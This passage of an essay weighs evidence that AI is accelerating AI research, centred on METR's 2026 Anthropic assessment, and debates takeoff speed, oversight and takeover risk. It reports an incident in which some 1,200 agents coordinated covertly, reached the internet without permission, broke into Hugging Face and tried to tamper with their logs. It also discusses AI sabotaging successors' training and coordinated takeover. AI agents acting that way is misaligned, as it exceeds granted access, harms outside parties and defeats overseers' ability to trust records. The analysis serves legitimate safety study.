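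Twenty-five interviews can't show what the whole field believes, and these took place more than a year before METR's report. People at AI companies may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have reasons to believe their work will change the world. Still, the interviews show that someone can consider automated AI research dangerous without a settled view on how fast it would go.

In many forecasts from late 2026, the most important part of the takeoff lasts between several months and a few years. That range doesn't fit either side's position in the 2008 debate well. Yudkowsky had allowed for a foom lasting two years, but a process that outsiders can measure as it happens leaves more room to respond than the sudden one he described.

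Hanson was closer on the length of the transition, which he expected to take several years. But he thought the gains would spread through the whole economy as many firms traded tools and ideas. METR measured an acceleration inside one company, while the world economy is still growing at roughly its usual rate. If Christiano's one-in-three outcome happened, a few companies might have superintelligence before most other firms had reorganised around the AI of 2026.

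## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the report a week later. METR measured how fast the company's models were improving, using internal data that AI companies rarely show to outsiders. Most other studies count lines of code or ask people how productive they feel.

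### Inside Anthropic

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

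METR's main measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the later rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

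That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the data.

The estimate has also risen as newer models entered the data. Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. We would expect the estimate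 to rise if progress were still accelerating, but a few high scores at the end of a short series can also steepen a trend line by chance, and nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

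This attribution is much less certain than the steeper slope. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another gave a "favored interpretation" that Anthropic blacked out, leaving only the label "redacted non-AI factor".

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it isn't confident in the result. The finding is also about whether progress can continue, not how fast.

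### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more for the cause of the speed-up and for the bottlenecks than for the slope.

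Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

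It is easier to trust METR's judgement because it had no financial stake in a high number and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors, but a high figure would trigger extra obligations under its safety policy.

That policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached it. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that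 it "may imminently meet" the condition of dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it is above or below 2.

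### Other explanations for the doubling

Anthropic's acceleration looks less unusual when compared with an earlier one. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic scoring) to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have done much of the research.

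The blogger nostalgebraist examined this break company by company in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. This doubling is visible in the public index without any unreleased models. Each company had therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, with Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training later.

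This is the best alternative to METR's explanation. It also weakens the argument, which Rodriguez reports, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster trend began with a change in training methods, and it lasted too. The highest score by any company's model on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since the 2024 break, so progress in the best public models has not clearly sped up a second time.

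But METR had Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. Anthropic also released its first reasoning model in February 2025, months before the slope changed, so a late start needs further explanation, such as a delay in large-scale training. Outsiders can't decide between the two explanations from the published data, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that nostalgebraist's alternative is about.

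Part of the rise may also come from a single jump. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new family of larger models, scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above it. If AI help had sped up all of Anthropic's research by then, we might have expected Opus 4.7 to score further above the line.

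dprkay tried several ways of drawing the lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos makes it 1.69. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. With so few models, these fits can't rule out a smoother acceleration, but they do show that a twofold average over the year needn't mean a twofold pace throughout.

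METR said it might be overestimating the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of the report. If the normal pace was 20 points a year and not 15, a slope of 29 is 1.45 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a similar figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's early scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

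The index could also mislead because it consists largely of tasks that a computer can check, and AI improves at these most easily. Companies also design training around the benchmarks, and researchers design new benchmarks around what the latest models can do. METR's 20 November study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The error could go either way. METR had evidence that AECI sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen again recently.

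These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| A self-reinforcing loop has begun | Anthropic's slope keeps getting steeper, and other companies speed up again as their models become as useful for research |
| New training methods or larger models gave a one-time gain | The slope stays near its new level or falls back, even as AI does more of the research |
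| Benchmarks exaggerate the gain | Scores keep climbing, but performance on new, open-ended research improves much more slowly |
| Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow | The speed-up shrinks in comparisons with other companies or a longer period, and the slope doesn't steepen further |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and METR's own explanation combines AI help with other causes. AI could have contributed even if the slope is steady. If AI doubled the pace of research and then gave no further increase, the result would be a straight line, as it would be after a one-time improvement in training. Only continued steepening would distinguish a feedback loop from a constant speed-up, and one year of scores is too short to show it clearly.

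### Tests outside the benchmarks

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could independently produce research that experts accept. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

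Unlike in most benchmarks, the agents could not have learned the answers from published work, and the judges knew the questions better than anyone. But the test covered only two papers, and the agents worked alone, whereas METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly as an assistant. An AI that writes all the code for a project and then draws poor conclusions can still save a good researcher weeks. By October, Anthropic also had newer models than those tested. The result is evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but only weak evidence about whether AI was doubling the pace of human research.

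The companies' own measures of automation are consistent with this. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in the same month. By its count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

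The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but they are the quickest quarter, or if people spend much of the saved time checking its output, the company may gain little speed. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the figures. A steep rise in the index is still good evidence that the division of labour at one company is changing quickly, but it isn't enough to predict when full automation will happen, because the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

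Controlled trials isolate the effect of AI better than any of these, since they compare the same kind of work with and without it. The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20 per cent longer on their tasks, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

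METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but it became harder to run as AI improved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the tools look less useful than they were. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The 2025 slowdown is therefore no guide to AI's effect in late 2026, although the earlier trial that found it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

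### Twelvefold workers and twofold progress

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR found in the company's models. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer such complicated numerical questions accurately.

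A programmer who uses AI to build a tool in an hour instead of two days may feel more than ten times as fast, even though she might never have built it without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The test is whether the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI but each employee could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considered a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely at the time.

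Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much the eightfold increase would raise researchers' total output. Coding is only part of their job, so the total should rise by less than eight times. On standard economic assumptions, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold in all his models. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before and that the code was no more verbose, which may overstate AI's effect. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion, others at METR disagreed with it, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

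Suppose, for example, that a researcher's output depends equally on her code and on everything else she does, so that multiplying either one by some factor multiplies her output by the square root of that factor. Eight times the code then makes her √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If code matters half as much as everything else, eight times the code makes her twice as productive.

The gain in AI progress is smaller still than the gain in researchers' labour, as Cotra explains. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress is multiplied by the square root of the gain in labour. If software accounts for half of AI progress, and growth in training compute, which hasn't sped up, accounts for the other half, the overall pace is the average of the new software pace and 1, where 1 is the old pace.

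| | Eight times the code | Researchers 4 times as productive | Researchers 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research labour | 2.8 | 4 | 12 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Reports of a twelvefold gain for each worker and roughly twofold faster progress can therefore both be accurate. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would at first require researchers to be about four to nine times as productive. That multiple has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She thinks it may now need to be about ten, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

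The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and it depends heavily on how well labour can replace experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if labour and compute have equal weight but are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), making researchers 12 times as productive makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, and no gain in labour could make it more than 1.5 times as fast. On that assumption, something besides their labour must have helped to double the pace. The polls can't settle which assumption about substitution is right, because their results are the least reliable numbers in the calculation.

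### The distance from doubling to days

Fitting ten years of progress into one week would require a pace about 520 times the old one, or eight more doublings beyond the first. Fitting them into a day would require almost eleven. If each further doubling took a year, ten years of progress per week would be eight years away. If the next took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all eight would take less than a year. We can't tell from a single measurement of the current pace which of these is closer to the truth. Neither would follow from Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

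The calculation that reconciles a twelvefold gain in labour with twofold progress can also be applied to an overall pace of 520. If training compute grows as before, software would have to improve about 1,040 times as fast as it used to. If this again takes the square of that gain in labour, researchers would need to be about a million times as productive, which is far beyond a twelvefold gain, even if that gain is real. The square-root rule is not reliable that far beyond the data. AI might learn to choose experiments so well that it needs far fewer of them, or it might run short of chips long before it reached such a pace.

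The time between models would also have to shrink. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training over roughly three months, or one every month or two. Leading models used to be a year or more apart. However, dprkay infers from dates the unreleased models share with public ones that some are versions of the same underlying models, which wouldn't have needed a full training run of their own. Ten rounds at this rate would take about a year, while a takeoff within a week would allow about 17 hours for each.

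## Does the danger depend on a takeoff within days?

If an AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within a week, people would get no useful warning once the takeoff began and no second attempt at making the AI safe. The project that built it would also be far ahead of all the others. A longer takeoff reduces each of these dangers, though not equally.

| | Days | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
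| Warning after the takeoff begins | None that anyone could act on | Some, mainly for people with access to the companies | Public measurements, accidents and economic effects |
| Learning from the failures of weaker AI | None | A few rounds at most | Many rounds |
| Lead of the first project | The takeoff ends before a rival can begin its own | Large, even if rivals are only months behind | Depends on how quickly rivals can catch up |

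How much warning outsiders get depends on their access to AI companies as well as on the speed of the takeoff. Anthropic let METR see unreleased models and internal records, which allowed METR to report that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies use new AI systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. A six-month takeoff could therefore surprise most governments, even if the people running it had expected it.

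People have already had some chances to learn from failures. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI and outside investigators could study this failure because the agents were not capable enough to prevent it. In a takeoff of days, a far more capable AI might exist before anyone had finished reading the records.

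The size of a lead depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leading company. If AI improves at twice the old pace, the leader makes six months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, before the rival reaches the leader's present position. At ten times the old pace, it makes two and a half years' worth. At 520 times, which would fit ten years of progress into a week, it makes 130 years' worth. Even a lead of two and a half years could be decisive in something like cyberwarfare.

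### Yudkowsky and Soares on a slow takeoff

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't reliably choose an AI system's goals because they train it without understanding how it works. They also argue that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more power, and that people couldn't recover from a failure with an AI able to take over the world.

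None of these steps is about speed. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call very rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say their case requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. "It doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly," they write.

The book's story of human extinction takes the same approach. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that can't improve itself much until well after it has defeated humanity, according to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book by the novelist and AI safety researcher Max Harms. They say in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction.

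They still think that possible thresholds are a reason to act early. They compare AI progress to reaching the moon. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway there and two days to travel the rest, so someone who had waited for the halfway point before paying attention would have had almost no time left. But the United States announced its plan to land on the moon eight years before the landing, and the preparations were hard to miss. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for AI to match people at everything, but it doesn't show that the last stage would come without warning.

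In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier objected that the argument does depend on an intelligence explosion, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain it. Harms quotes her as saying that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". People could then correct mistakes made with weaker systems before building stronger ones.

Harms replies by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Even if engineers have learned a great deal from flying many spacecraft, they may get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Likewise, people can practise on weaker AI for years, but the first real test will still come with the first AI that could take over the world.

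Harms is right about that test, but practice can greatly improve the chance of passing it, and he agrees that going slowly helps. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI. Harms argues that they may not, because an AI that couldn't take over the world has little use for plans to do so, and its good behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to a more capable successor's. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether safety methods developed for one generation of models still work on the next. A takeoff over several years would allow many such checks, though none on an AI that could take over.

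Ruling out a takeoff within days therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A critic would have to show that AI won't surpass us, that developers will learn to control its goals in time, or that people could recover if developers failed. A slow takeoff makes it more likely that developers will learn in time, but doesn't guarantee it. Christiano, who long expected a gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

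### If no project gets far ahead

Hanson's main doubt was always whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that a single project could take over the world within weeks only if it improved software faster than the rest of the world combined. He couldn't see what would give it such an advantage.

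Feedback alone wouldn't be enough for one project to pull ahead, because better software would also help everyone else write better software. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them. Hanson compared the development of AI to that of industry, which needed thousands of inventions and was spread over thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it would involve iron and coal, might have wrongly pictured one blacksmith creating it by himself and using it to make everyone submit to him.

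If AI develops in this way, its dangers should be more like those of other powerful technologies. There could still be accidents, misuse and wars, but many organisations would have advanced AI and could limit what any one of them did with it. Hanson accepted that the economic gains might be uneven.

Hanson's argument has become less convincing in one respect. He assumed that innovators usually sell access to their improvements, but AI companies can sell one model while using a better, unreleased one for their own research, so they keep both the revenue and the advantage. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* adds that how widely power is spread depends on what AI improves. An explosion driven by software alone would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. Power would be spread among more countries if the explosion also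 required better chips, and more widely still if it required AI to transform the factories that make them. Since factories take time to build, the explosions that spread power most widely are also likely to be slower.

Even if several companies keep pace with each other, their AI systems may still be dangerous to people. Harms quotes the book's alternative story, in which thousands of superhuman AIs wait for the right day to act together. Hanson's argument gives reason to think a takeover by one company or one machine is less likely, but it doesn't show that people could control many machines more capable than themselves.

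### What acceleration would do to oversight

The warning in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues doesn't depend on a takeoff within days. The group, which includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is concerned with an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. In their main illustration, AI takes over all AI research, software efficiency first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. The calculation ignores bottlenecks such as compute, and they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

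They expect oversight to suffer because people would do less of the research. Researchers who no longer run the experiments have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. AI could help with the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make AI checking reliable enough. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend could then sabotage the training of its successors. Anthropic also says full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, which would make it more important to secure and monitor AI systems.

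Speed makes this worse. If AI produces ten times as many experiments a week and the number of human reviewers stays the same, the reviewers can spend only a tenth as long on each experiment. But people can also lose oversight slowly. A company that let AI do nearly all its research for five years might have fewer people able to check the work than one that did so for five weeks. This danger depends heavily on how much of the work people hand over, so a slow takeoff doesn't remove it.

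Chan and colleagues also worry about the balance of power. Governments, companies and courts can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might attack first, so the prospect of an explosion could cause a conflict even if no explosion followed.

They acknowledge several reasons why the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or cybersecurity long before it became superhuman at everything else. New technologies would still need experiments, materials and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power.

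### Noah Smith's objection

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that people should spend less time debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen, because a complete halt to AI development is unrealistic. He also thinks halving the pace of progress would do little good, because it would only move the explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030, and safety researchers couldn't keep up once it began.

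This argument is much stronger for a takeoff in days than for a longer one. Halving the speed of a week-long takeoff would give people only one more week, while halving the speed of a two-year takeoff would give them two more years, and they could use what they learned in the first months to decide what to do next. The years before a takeoff could also be more useful than Smith suggests, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues note.

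Smith also argues that steady progress may be just as dangerous as a sudden takeoff. In about three years, AI went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers to solving a famous mathematical problem, and few people call that an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most areas within fairly few years anyway. Even smooth progress could have sudden effects on the economy, because businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough.

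He is right that some dangers depend only on what AI can do. An AI that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous whether it took three weeks or thirty years to develop. But many risks depend on whether the defence is ready first. Suppose a dangerous ability is three years away at the current pace, and a safeguard against it takes two years to put in place. If work on the safeguard starts now, it will be ready a year early. But if AI research becomes three times as fast and the safeguard still takes two years, it will be ready a year late.

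Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders may be able to use AI to work nearly as fast as attackers.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the best general answer to Smith. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI development more than it sped up safety research, discussion within companies or society's ability to respond. Each new model would also be a larger step beyond the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A company a few months ahead would have a larger lead, and one AI with the wrong goals might be able to corrupt all its successors. Eth and Davidson add that adequate safeguards could quickly become insufficient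 even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

These are reasons to care whether progress takes two years or twenty, and they apply to a takeoff in months as well as one in days. Smith's argument is still a useful warning against assuming that steady progress is safe.

### Preparing for days or for years

To prepare for a takeoff in days, people would have to put every important safeguard in place before it began. A company would need to run its most capable research systems on secure computers cut off from the internet, decide in advance what would make it stop them, and be able to do so immediately. It would also need to work out beforehand how to give AI safe goals, using only evidence from weaker systems. A law passed in response to the first signs of a takeoff would come too late. These precautions could be expensive and might prove unnecessary, although even a small chance of catastrophe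 can justify some of them.

If a takeoff lasted several years, governments would have time to notice and correct mistakes in their rules. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and consider placing independent auditors inside some of them. Governments could also limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, then tighten or relax the limit as they learned more. They also warn that officials could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone benefits such as new medicines.

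A takeoff in months would require some of both approaches. METR published its report on Anthropic twelve weeks after starting work there. At twice the old pace, those twelve weeks contained about half a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, they would contain more than two years of progress, so the results would be badly out of date when they appeared. Auditors would need continuous access instead of occasional visits, and governments would have to agree beforehand on which measurements would trigger a slowdown. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Transformer quotes Davidson as saying that the period when the most extreme risks are emerging is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously".
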